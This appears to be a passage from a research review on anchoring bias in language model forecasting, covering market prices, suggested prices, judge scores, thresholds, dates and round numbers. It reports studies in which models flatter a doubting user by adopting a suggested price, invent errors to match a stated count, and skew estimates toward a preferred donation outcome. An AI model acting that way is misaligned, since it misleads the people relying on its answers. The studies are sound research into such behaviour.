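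They also calculated which weighted average of the market price and the system's forecast would have been most accurate. On the ForecastBench questions, the best weights were 0.87 for the system and 0.14 for the price. The system's score here matches that of the version with search and price, so it had probably been given the price. If so, its forecasts already reflected most of the useful information in the price. But with only 76 questions, the 95 percent interval for the price's weight runs from 0 to 0.58. The method also restricts both weights to between 0 and 1, so it can't detect whether a system stays too close to the price.

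The result was different for 1,610 harder forecasts from actively traded markets. The price scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, and the best weights were 0.67 for the price and 0.33 for the system. This combination scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not. These figures imply that the system's forecasts were typically about 21 percentage points from the price, and that the best combined forecast was only a third of the way from the price to the system's forecast.

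#### Telling the model to start from the price

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested whether the way a prompt presents a market price changes how well a model uses it. They used 856 markets on whether a company would say a particular word in its next earnings call. GPT-5.1 received news and the previous call's transcript from a week before the call. In one version, the prompt listed the market price as more information. In another, called market-conditioned prompting, they told the model to treat the price as a starting probability and revise it using the text.

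| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| News and transcript only | 0.1991 |
| News, transcript and price as plain text | 0.1674 |
| Market-conditioned prompting | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70 percent price, 30 percent market-conditioned forecast | 0.1392 |

Both versions with the price were much better than the unaided forecast, but neither beat the price alone. Only the mixture beat it, by 0.001. That difference could easily be chance, especially since the 856 markets cover only 70 earnings calls and markets on the same call are probably related.

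The scores also let us estimate whether the model moved too far from the price. If *α* is the weight on the price, the Brier score of a mixture is

$$B_{\text{mix}} = \alpha B_{\text{price}} + (1-\alpha)B_{\text{model}} - \alpha(1-\alpha)D$$

where *D* is the average squared difference between the price and the model's forecast. With the scores for market-conditioned prompting and an *α* of 0.7, *D* comes to about 0.0145, so the model typically ended up 12 percentage points from the price. The mixture is most accurate when *α* is about 0.73. The model should therefore have moved only about a quarter as far from the price as it did, which corresponds to a slope of about −0.73 in the test.

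GPT-5.1 gave an informative anchor too little weight, even when prompted to start from it, which is the opposite of the usual anchoring error. Some of the excess movement away from the anchor may be random variation between answers. When Alur and colleagues averaged ten forecasts per question, the Brier score on a larger set of ForecastBench questions improved from 0.118 to 0.114. Averaging several answers might also bring GPT-5.1's forecasts closer to the best mixture.

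Kim and colleagues argue that the model helps most when the market is uncertain. They examined the 70 markets where the price and the model's forecast were on opposite sides of 50 percent. When the price was between 50 and 70 percent, the model was closer to the truth in 22 of 38 cases, which is not clearly better than a coin toss. When the price was above 70 percent, the market was closer in 13 of 14. These results support deferring to a confident market more strongly than they support overruling an uncertain one.

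### Analysts' ratings, true and faked

In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave language models 8,868 analyst reports on companies and asked for a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. Each report begins with a sentence giving the analyst's own rating. They left that sentence in, removed it, or replaced the rating with a different one. Because ratings are categories, an anchoring index can't be computed, but the share of answers that match the report's rating measures something similar.

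GPT-5's rating matched the analyst's on 87.4 percent of reports without the analyst's rating and 94.6 percent with it. This small increase is hard to interpret because the rest of the report usually supports the analyst's view. When the report included a false rating, GPT-5 gave that rating 33.5 percent of the time. Without any rating, it had differed from the analyst on only 12.6 percent of reports, so it would have given the false rating at most that often without seeing it. The false rating therefore changed its answer on at least a fifth of the reports. GPT-4 gave the false rating 48.8 percent of the time, and Mistral-7B 60.4 percent. Gemma-7B gave it only 11.5 percent of the time, which its ordinary disagreement with analysts could explain.

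Hu and Zhao also compared the ratings with later stock returns, which they divided into 30 percent bullish, 40 percent neutral and 30 percent bearish. The analysts' ratings were correct about 33 percent of the time, and so were most models' ratings when the models were given the analysts' ratings. Always answering "neutral" would have been correct 40 percent of the time. By this measure the true ratings also deserved little weight, although it was reasonable to expect them to be useful.

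### A price suggested by the user

In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to set the price of a premium T-shirt. The prompt gave the production cost ($12 at launch), the target profit margin and competitors' prices. When the prompt suggested no price, Claude's answers averaged $63.71 and GPT's averaged $56.97. Other prompts added a sentence saying that someone, such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey, had suggested a certain price.

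The table shows how far each suggestion moved the average price, and what share of the distance to the suggestion that represents.

| Suggestion to Claude | Shift | Share of distance | Suggestion to GPT | Shift | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 2% | $10 | −$5.26 | 11% |
| $30 | −$4.35 | 13% | $26 | −$8.30 | 27% |
| $52 | −$5.38 | 46% | $47 | −$4.51 | 45% |
| $78 | +$6.41 | 45% | $70 | +$11.42 | 88% |
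| $100 | +$5.40 | 15% | $90 | +$17.76 | 54% |
| $160 | +$5.20 | 5% | $160 | +$12.74 | 12% |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | 0% | $1,000 | +$5.55 | 1% |

For the two suggestions closest to the models' own prices, the anchoring index (calculated from means) is about 0.45 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT. Both models gave much less weight to implausible prices, as a sensible adviser would. The $52 suggestion lowered Claude's price by $7.92 when it came from McKinsey and by $2.66 when it came from an intern.

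When a suggestion of $58 came from an intern, GPT raised its price by about $6, past the suggestion, even though its own average was already almost $58. A pull toward $58 can't explain this, so the added sentence must have had some other effect. This problem affects the index less than the individual shifts, because an effect that raises the price after both suggestions cancels out.

The T-shirt has no correct price, so the experiment can test whether a model is consistent but not whether an index of 0.45 is too high. In a second version, the model gave its own price before the user asked whether it was sure and mentioned the suggestion. Claude adopted the $78 suggestion exactly in 97.5 percent of these conversations, compared with 14.8 percent when it came at the start. GPT adopted its $70 suggestion in 32.1 percent, up from 7.0 percent. Both versions gave the same facts about the T-shirt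 and the same suggestion, so the evidence can't justify such a large difference in weight. The user's expression of doubt is the likelier cause, which makes this closer to sycophancy than to anchoring.

### Earlier scores and the model's own earlier answers

Companies also use language models as judges to score other models' work, and the judge's prompt may include the score from a previous round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition than when the prompt included neither. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. With a passing score of 4, Claude's pass rate fell by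 22 percentage points.

The judges did not know that the previous scores were random, and a low score from an earlier round would normally be a reason for doubt, so the drop doesn't prove that they reasoned badly. It does mean that their scores were not independent. The judges may have reacted mostly to the fact that the text had failed before, rather than to the number itself. In a few cases examined more closely, mainly with GPT-4.1, adding the information about the earlier round changed the scores considerably, while changing the previous score from one low value to another made comparatively little difference. All the previous scores were low, so we can't calculate an anchoring index or tell whether a high score would have raised the judges' scores.

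A model's own earlier answer can also be an anchor, but the evidence for this is thin. Claude readily dropped its first price, which suggests that its own answer had little effect on it. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) measured how models' stated confidence changed as they built on their own earlier answers to 150 questions. Confidence fell slightly in Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose slightly on open-ended questions in GPT-5.2, and did not change significantly in Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results concern confidence, though, and a model could become less confident without changing its numerical estimate.

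### Models and analysts compared

| | Analysts and economists | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the anchor | Figures they meet in their work, such as last month's value or the industry median | The prompt, a web search or an earlier part of the conversation |
| Size | 4 to 42 percent extra weight on past values in Campbell and Sharpe's ten US series | From almost no pull to complete adoption, depending on the model and the prompt |
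| Incentives | Reputation, and good relations with companies and banks | No career to protect, but training can reward agreement with the user |
| Error pattern | Consensus usually too close to past values; earnings forecasts too optimistic | Some forecasts too far from the consensus or market price; strong pull from plausible suggestions |

The effect sizes in the table are not directly comparable, because an anchoring index, such as the 0.45 for a suggested price, also includes influence from the anchor that may be justified. The market-conditioned forecasts come closest to a shared measure. In those forecasts, the model's error had the opposite sign from the error in most of the economists' series.

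Models can inherit the effects of human incentives from their input. In *Fin-Bias*, 72 percent of the 8,868 analyst reports were bullish and only 26 reports were bearish. Hu and Zhao cite earlier research that attributes such optimism to overconfidence and ties to investment banking. A model that gives the ratings too much weight will pass on some of this optimism.

The difference in error patterns may come partly from comparing a group with an individual. Campbell and Sharpe studied the average of many forecasters, in which most random variation cancels out. GPT-5.1's market-conditioned forecasts and the single Claude agent's estimates still contain all their random variation, which makes a forecaster look as if it moves too far from the anchor. A fairer comparison would compare the average of many model forecasts with the consensus, or single model forecasts with those of individual economists.

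Nobody appears to have published a study that applies Campbell and Sharpe's regression to language model forecasts. The closest work is *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023), which compares GPT's expectations with a quarterly survey of professional forecasters. The paper uses a related regression that tests whether forecasters' latest revisions predict their errors. A positive slope means that they react too little to news. The paper finds a positive correlation between GPT's expectations and the professionals' errors, but this does not show whether the model's own errors depend on how far its forecast is from last month's figure.

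LiveMacroEval already has most of the data for the regression, which would use a model's last estimate, the previous figure and the actual result for each release. The comparison with the Bloomberg consensus covers about 49 releases per model, enough to detect a bias that explains at least 8 percent of the variance in the errors. Half of the ten series in Campbell and Sharpe's table had a bias that large. Averaging each model's estimates over the last day before the release would reduce random variation.

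## Thresholds, dates and round figures

Forecasting questions usually contain numbers. "Will inflation exceed 3 percent by December 2027?" has a threshold and a deadline, and a model will probably answer it with a round percentage such as 35 or 40. These numbers can affect a forecast even when nobody has shown the model a past value, a consensus or a price.

### Thresholds

People who write forecasting questions tend to choose thresholds that the outcome could fall on either side of, so a threshold is often an informative anchor. If a model knows little about inflation and is asked whether the rate will exceed 3 percent, it could reasonably guess a rate near 3 percent. It makes a mistake if it also moves its estimate toward a threshold that someone chose for an unrelated reason.

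Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt also mentioned a bet. In one version, the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Another version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would send the donation to the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8's estimates did so about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6's about 58 percent.

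Betley and colleagues mainly studied models' values, but a follow-up also bears on anchoring. They moved the threshold separating low from high answers to the 20th or the 80th percentile of the model's usual answers. On one question, when a low answer led to the good donation, Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave much higher estimates with the high threshold than with the low one. They describe this as strong anchoring but give no effect size.

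A preference for the good donation could produce the same result without any anchoring. Suppose a model's usual answers are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and it keeps revising its estimate until it lands on the good side. (The written reasoning of Claude models often looks like this.) The median answers would then be:

| Good side | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 10 | 40 |
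| Above the threshold | 60 | 90 |
| Average of the two | 35 | 65 |

The averages give an anchoring index of (65 − 35) / (80 − 20) = 0.5, a typical human value, although the threshold itself doesn't draw answers toward it in this example. Comparing these answers with the unanchored ones would help identify anchoring. Here, the preference for an answer below 80 lowers the median from 50 to 40. If the real model's median rose above 50 instead, anchoring would be the better explanation.

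A bet in which neither side is the good one would be a cleaner test. Betley and colleagues tried several pairs of similar charities, including two that fight malaria, and found no preference between those two. They used only the median threshold in that test, so repeating it with the 20th and 80th percentiles would isolate the effect of the threshold.

The same study provides some evidence that models anchor on their own first estimates. When the first estimate in Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning was on the good side, its final answer was also on the good side 92 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent when the first estimate was on the bad side. However, the first estimate also reflects assumptions, such as the number of spots per giraffe, that the model may have good reasons to keep. Inserting a random first estimate would separate the two explanations.

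#### A number stated as fact

A number can have a much stronger effect when the prompt presents it as the answer. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 short passages with three to seven language errors each. Yang told the models in one prompt that the passage had exactly two more errors than it did, and in another that it had exactly two fewer. This difference of four changed the average count by 3.3 to 3.7 in the four GPT and Claude models, which gives an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94. The index was only about 0.04 and 0.05 in the two Gemini models.

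The GPT and Claude models repeated the higher number exactly in 93 to 100 percent of their answers, which looks more like copying than the partial pull of ordinary anchoring. The prompt also told them to find that many errors, so they may just have followed the instruction. In one passage, GPT-4o reported a single real error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt stated that there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more. Yang acknowledges that the experiment can't separate anchoring from imitation or obedience. The Gemini models' low index is also ambiguous, because they reported two or three errors too few whatever the prompt stated.

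The results for GPT-5.4 show that a false number can make an answer more accurate. Without a number, it overcounted the errors by 7.3 on average. The inflated number reduced the overcount to two, which raised its counting score from 0.58 to 0.82, but its score for locating the errors fell slightly, from 0.20 to 0.17. An anchor can therefore improve an estimate without improving the analysis behind it. Likewise, a forecast that gets closer to the truth after the model sees a number may not reflect better analysis.

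### Dates

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether a language model's forecasts shift toward a deadline, the stated current date or the end of its training data. Surveys of people suggest that this is worth testing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers about future milestones using two versions of each question, one asking for the probability of reaching the milestone within 10, 25 or 50 years and the other for the year by which the probability would be 10, 50 or 90 percent. A forecaster with a consistent view should give matching answers to both, but the wording affected the answers to every prediction question. The deadlines may have acted as anchors, but so may the percentages in the other version.

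The current date can also be an anchor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, in a limited dataset, past predictions of human-level AI tend to place it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. A model that followed this pattern would move its forecast one year later for every year added to the date in the prompt.

Companies that provide access to models commonly add the current date to the prompt without showing it to users (*Dating the Model*, 2026), so the same question may reach the model with a different number every day. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) varied this date over 1,096 days and measured how the output changed. For some models the output changed more with the year, for others with the month or the day. Both papers used standard benchmark questions, so they don't show that the date pulls forecasts in any particular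 direction. A test on forecasts would also need a control for trivial changes, because upgrading one software library changed 10 of 32 responses in a pilot for *The Date You Didn't Set*.

A model that reports the right date may still partly treat an earlier year as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave open models phrases such as "In 2027 there" and compared the probabilities of past verbs with those of present and future ones. The year at which "is" or "will" becomes more likely than "was" indicates which year the model treats as the present. In 13 base models, the switch came on average less than a year from the end of the training data. Stating a different current year in the prompt changed the year that models reported in 94.6 percent of cases, but changed the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7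 percent. If the same is true of forecasts, a model might count "five years from now" from the wrong year.

The date when the training data ends is the hardest of the three to test, because researchers cannot easily change it. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained models further on text with shifted years, and the year implied by the verbs matched the target in only one of eight models. Comparing models whose training data ends at different times is easier, but such models usually differ in many other ways.

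Some evidence suggests that a model's answers can change abruptly at a particular time horizon. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Claude models chose a long-term option at most 3 percent of the time when the stated horizon was under ten years, and 99 percent of the time at ten years. A sharp cutoff can be sensible in a choice between options like this one, but it usually would not be in a forecast, because the probability that something has happened tends to grow gradually.

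#### How to test for date effects

A researcher can run a simple consistency test by asking a model, in separate prompts, for the probability that an event will happen by 2030, the probability that it will happen by 2040, and the year by which it is as likely as not to have happened. If the answers are 20 percent, 60 percent and 2045, the two probabilities put the median year between 2030 and 2040, which contradicts the third answer. At least one of the answers must have depended on the form of the question.

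*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures such contradictions by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model. In this example, a bettor could pay $0.50 for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens by 2045, and sell a similar contract for 2040 at $0.60. The bettor keeps at least $0.10, or $0.05 per contract, because the 2045 contract pays whenever the 2040 contract does.

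When Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns, the average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this profit tenfold. Their method doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so it would work today for questions about 2040.

An inconsistency shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not that the deadline in the question shifted it. To test for anchoring, we can ask in one prompt whether the event will happen before or after 2030, and in another use 2040 instead. Both prompts then ask for the median year. If the typical answers are 2036 and 2040, the anchoring index is (2040 − 2036) / (2040 − 2030) = 0.4. A model could still reasonably treat the year in the question as a hint, so a second version should say that the year came from a random-number generator.

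The stated current date is informative, so the change it causes in a forecast should be compared with the change it justifies. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, its probability of happening by the end of 2036 is 65 percent at the start of 2027. If it has not happened by the start of 2029, the probability falls to 57 percent, because two fewer years remain. A change in the forecast is an error only if it is larger or smaller than this.

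### Round numbers in answers

There is much more evidence that models tend to answer with round numbers than that a round number in the prompt affects their answers differently from a precise one. The two claims are easy to confuse.

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models to divide the savings of 1,000 imaginary clients among 20 investment products. Without web search, between 89 and 100 percent of the allocations were multiples of 5 percent, depending on the model. Their bias index compares this share with the 20 percent that would be multiples of 5 if every whole number were equally likely:

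$$b = \frac{\hat{p}_5 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20}$$

For a model with a share of 97 percent, the index is (0.97 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.96. An index of 0 means that multiples of 5 are not overrepresented, and an index of 1 means that every allocation is a multiple of 5.

Ross and Lo call this round-number anchoring, but it is round-number clustering, because nothing in the prompt suggested these percentages. It isn't clearly a mistake, since nobody knows whether a client should have 20 or 21 percent in bonds, and a human adviser would probably also choose 20.

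With compulsory web search, the share of round numbers fell to between 63 and 69 percent in the GPT-5.4 models but only to 96 percent in GPT-4o. Diversification doesn't explain this difference. Spreading the money over more products would produce smaller and less round allocations, but GPT-4o's portfolios became more diversified than those of any GPT-5.4 model, and almost all its allocations were still round numbers.

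Models' statements of confidence are even more concentrated. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of its answers. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, but only 85 percent of those answers were correct. Rounding to the nearest 5 changes a number by at most 2.5, so most of that 10-point gap must be overconfidence rather than rounding.

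Agreement between models on a round number is weak evidence that the number is right. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI. The median was 10.0 percent, although the prompt allowed as many decimal places as needed. Kauk suggests that the models may agree partly because they share training data. They may also have chosen 10 because it is a convenient figure for a small but serious risk. Kauk did not examine rounding, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

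#### When models avoid round numbers

Models avoid round numbers in some contexts. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open models for a random whole number and calculated the probability of each possible answer. With a range of 1 to 100, the typical instruction-tuned model gave multiples of 10 almost none of the probability they would have if all numbers were equally likely. It gave other multiples of 5 only 16 percent of their fair share. The base models gave both groups about their fair share, so the avoidance apparently comes from the further training.

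These were mostly small open models, so the comparison with the GPT models is indirect. Still, the difference probably arises because the requests call for different kinds of numbers. In ordinary writing, 20 percent looks like a sensible allocation, while 17 looks like a random number. A general preference for round-number words or tokens would have affected both tasks in the same way. A researcher who lets a model choose its own "random" anchors will therefore get hardly any round ones.

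#### Rounding by financial analysts

Earnings forecasts provide a better benchmark than allocations or confidence because companies report actual earnings to the cent. Herrmann and Thomas (2005), in *Rounding of Analyst Forecasts*, found that analysts' forecasts of earnings per share fall on multiples of five cents much more often than actual earnings do. The rounded forecasts were less accurate and tended to come from analysts who appeared less informed and made less effort. Dechow and You (2012), in *Analysts' Motives for Rounding EPS Forecasts*, linked rounding to incentives, finding that analysts rounded more when a company brought their employer less business.

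This error differs from analysts' anchoring on past values, because a forecaster can round to the nearest five cents without staying close to any earlier figure. A round forecast may also be a sign of less careful work. Dai and Wang's results offer a faint parallel, since the models with the most concentrated confidence values tended to be worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. But they compared only six models, and effort and incentives are less natural explanations for models than for analysts. A direct comparison would count how often models' earnings forecasts and the actual earnings end in 0 or 5 cents.

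### Round and precise anchors

People often adjust less from a precise number than from a round one of about the same size, as Janiszewski and Uy found in *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment* (2008). Someone who starts from $5,000 may think in steps of hundreds of dollars, while someone who starts from $4,985 may think in smaller steps and so stay closer to it. A precise price can also suggest that the seller calculated it carefully, and it is reasonable to adjust less from a more informative number. However, experts can react badly to an extremely precise price because they see no justification for it, as Loschelder and colleagues showed in *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (2016).

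There is hardly any evidence on how round numbers affect language models' estimates. *CBEval* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o-mini choose between two stocks and varied the stated percentage of the time that one of them made a loss. The probability of choosing that stock should have fallen steadily as the percentage rose, but it spiked at multiples of 10. This suggests that the model responded differently to round numbers in the prompt. However, GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and it was making a choice rather than an estimate, so the result doesn't show whether round numbers pull estimates more or less strongly than other numbers do.

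A proper test would compare the effect of an anchor such as 4,000 with the average effect of 3,970 and 4,030, which are equally far from it. The prompt should describe all three as random, because otherwise the precise numbers may look better informed. Percentages are a poor choice for this test because answers cluster on round numbers, which can look like a pull toward a round anchor and can hide the copying of a precise one.

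### How much accuracy rounding costs

For most probability forecasts, the cost of rounding is tiny. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right is unavoidable, so an error in the stated probability increases the expected loss by the square of that error. Rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points produces errors of up to 2.5 points. If these errors are evenly spread, rounding adds 0.05²/12, or about 0.0002, on average and about 0.0006 at most. Rounding to the nearest 10 points adds about 0.0008 on average.

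GPT-5.1's forecasts for earnings-call markets scored about 0.007 worse than the market price, even when it started from that price. Rounding to multiples of 5 would account for only about 3 percent of a gap that size. When GPT-5.2 states 95 percent confidence, it is right 85 percent of the time. A 10-point error like this worsens the score by 0.01, about 50 times as much as the rounding does.

Models may not have more precise information about their confidence than multiples of 5 can express. Dai and Wang also asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20, which has 21 levels, the same number as the multiples of 5 from 0 to 100. All seven models in this comparison separated their right and wrong answers better on the coarser scale, though some improved only slightly.

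The main exception is rare events. Rounding 2 percent up to 5 percent worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0009, but it makes the event look two and a half times as likely, which matters a lot to an insurer. The logarithmic score reflects this better because it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Its expected penalty for rounding 2 percent to 5 is about seven times its penalty for rounding 53 percent to 50, although both errors are 3 points. Rounding 1 percent down to 0 brings an infinite penalty if the event happens.

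Rounding can also distort measurements of anchoring. Suppose a model rounds its answers to multiples of 5, and an anchor 10 points higher raises its unrounded estimate by 2 points, a true index of 0.2. If the estimate rises from 71 to 73, the answers are 70 and 75, and the measured index is 0.5. If the estimate rises from 68 to 70, both answers are 70, and the measured index is 0. These errors mostly cancel out over many questions, but they make a result from a single question unreliable. Where a model's probabilities are available, researchers can average over its possible answers, as *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) does to produce forecasts. If a model gives "70" a probability of 60 percent and "75" a probability of 40 percent, the average is 72, so small effects of an anchor become visible.

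## Debiasing by changing the instructions

A simple way to reduce anchoring is to leave the number in place and tell the forecaster to treat it differently. Psychologists have tried this on people with warnings, rewards, training and requests for counterarguments. Most of these methods can be adapted into a few lines of a prompt.

Any instruction that weakens the pull of an irrelevant anchor improves the estimate, but weakening the pull of an informative one can make the forecast worse. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 moved too far from the market price, and the opposite instruction, to start from the price, improved its forecasts.

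### Warnings and incentives

Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, asked students how many physicians the local phone book listed. Before answering, most students compared that quantity with a high ID number on a note. In one experiment with 58 students, half could win a dinner for two by giving the most accurate answer to the physician question. The rest could win the same prize for an unrelated question about varieties of rice. Offering the prize for the physician question did not reduce the effect of the ID number, though such a small experiment could have missed a moderate reduction.

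A larger experiment with 408 students tested warnings. Students who saw no ID number estimated 219 physicians on average. Others read beforehand that a large number in their heads would raise their estimates, and that they should avoid this. Their average estimates still ranged from 487 to 539, depending on the wording and timing of the warning. Another group read, falsely, that large numbers lower estimates, and their average was 641. The students seem to have corrected in the direction they were told, but not by enough. Wilson and colleagues argue that people cannot observe how much a number has influenced them, so they don't know how much to correct. Even students who reported no influence had an average estimate of 365.

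Warnings and incentives may work better when the anchor comes from the person's own thinking. Someone who wonders at what temperature vodka freezes might start from the freezing point of water, knowing that it is too high. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (Epley and Gilovich, 2005) found that warnings and incentives affected answers to questions like this, but not to questions that supplied the anchor. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two later replications, one failed and one mixed, and neither supports the claim about warnings.

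Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offer a different explanation. In their experiments, motivation to be accurate made people adjust further from an anchor if they were certain which direction was right, whether or not they had generated the anchor themselves. It made no difference if they were uncertain. People who start from water's freezing point know which way to adjust, but they often don't when an experimenter supplies the number.

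#### Telling a model to ignore the number

One of Vaccaro's three system prompts offered the model an incentive, but she did not report its effect separately. There is more evidence on instructions to ignore the anchor. Lou and Sun tested one in 2024 on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with three other prompts that asked the model to reason step by step, to state its principles before answering, or to reflect on its answer and correct it.

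They used 12 questions from a prediction game, each with a high or a low prediction by a named player as the anchor. For example, the model had to predict the temperature in Ottawa the following Sunday. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and a player's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. The table shows the anchoring index, calculated from the mean answers and averaged over the 12 questions.

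| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the four prompts noticeably reduced anchoring. In an earlier test that Lou and Sun cite, Nguyen's instruction to "ignore our previous conversation" did not reduce it consistently either.

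The prompt's wording may have undermined the instruction to ignore the prediction. It described the prediction as an expert's answer, which is a reason to trust it, and also included an instruction to base the guess on the information provided. The predictions were also plausible hints, so the experiment doesn't test whether these models can disregard an arbitrary number.

Newer models may not need to be told to ignore arbitrary numbers. Estimates from GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved toward numbers that Jhang described as random, but moved almost halfway toward the same numbers when they were presented as coming from a reliable source. Stating where a number came from lets the model weight it accordingly, whereas "ignore it" asks for zero weight even when the number is informative. None of these studies compared the two instructions in the same model on the same questions, so the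 advantage of stating the source is still a conjecture.

### Considering the opposite

The selective accessibility account proposes that an anchor works by bringing to mind facts that fit it. If so, recalling facts that don't fit should weaken the anchor's effect. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested this on 60 car experts in Germany (44 mechanics and 16 dealers), all with more than five years of experience.

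An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent to each expert's workplace and asked whether the dent was worth repairing. The possible repair job gave the experts a reason to take the question seriously, and they could inspect the car throughout. An independent expert had estimated that a dealer would buy the car for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500. As an anchor, the experimenter mentioned that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks in one condition and 5,000 in the other. Half of the experts then had to give arguments against his figure before they estimated the car's value.

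The arguments reduced the effect of the anchor. In an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson, which Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer describe, the method removed the effect. Participants compared the probability of a Republican victory in the next presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. The digits influenced the estimates of people who gave a reason that fitted the anchor or gave no reason, but not the estimates of those who gave a reason against it.

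Politeness may also explain the result of the car experiment. A mechanic may hesitate to tell a customer that his car is worth far less than he thinks, and a request for counterarguments gives the mechanic permission to disagree. To test this, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer examined whether experts who produced more counterarguments were less anchored, a pattern that politeness would not easily explain. Sycophancy could have the same effect in a language model, so a test on models should attribute the anchor to a random-number generator.

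In a second experiment, the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments were additive. This suggests that counterarguments offset the anchor's effect without preventing it. If so, they could overcorrect. When a random number has no effect on a model's estimate, listing reasons why the number is too high might push the estimate too low.

#### Asking for independent criteria

Neither Lou and Sun nor Huang and colleagues asked a model to argue against the anchor. The closest prompt is Huang and colleagues' Anti-DP, which they give to the model after it has answered. The model then has up to 128 tokens to describe how it would approach the question without any reference value and set out its own criteria, before answering again. This turns its attention away from the anchor without requiring it to explain why the anchor is wrong.

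Anti-DP and three simpler prompts were tested on two small open models, using the SynAnchors questions. The table shows the share of questions that counted as anchored.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, comparison questions | Llama-3.1-8B, random-number questions | Qwen2.5-7B, comparison questions | Qwen2.5-7B, random-number questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Think cautiously | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
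| With a background fact | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Rethink the answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Own criteria first (Anti-DP) | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

Anti-DP halved the share of anchored comparison questions in Llama and reduced it by a fifth in Qwen. The average anchoring index fell from 0.39 to 0.31 in Llama and from 0.46 to 0.34 in Qwen. These were the largest improvements from any prompt, and they fit the theory, because comparison questions are the ones that make the model evaluate the anchor as a possible answer.

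On the random-number questions, all four prompts made the results worse in both models. A prompt about reference values may draw the model's attention to a number it would otherwise have disregarded, but this can't explain why the plain advice to think cautiously also raised the share slightly. Part of the effect may come from the measure, which would also count changes caused by the extra instruction itself. A fair test would give the same instruction with and without the anchor.

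The background facts may also have introduced new anchors. For a question about how many billion pieces of plastic packaging British homes throw away each year, the added fact was that the country has about 27.8 million households. This number is useful for a calculation, but it could also act as an anchor.

### Teaching people and models about bias

People can be trained before they meet an anchor. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge et al., 2015) compared an educational video with a computer game that gave players practice and personal feedback. Its second experiment covered anchoring, representativeness (judging probability by resemblance) and projection (assuming that others think like oneself). According to Medical Xpress (2016), the game reduced the three biases by about 32 percent immediately and 24 percent in the long term, while the video reduced them by 25 and 19 percent.

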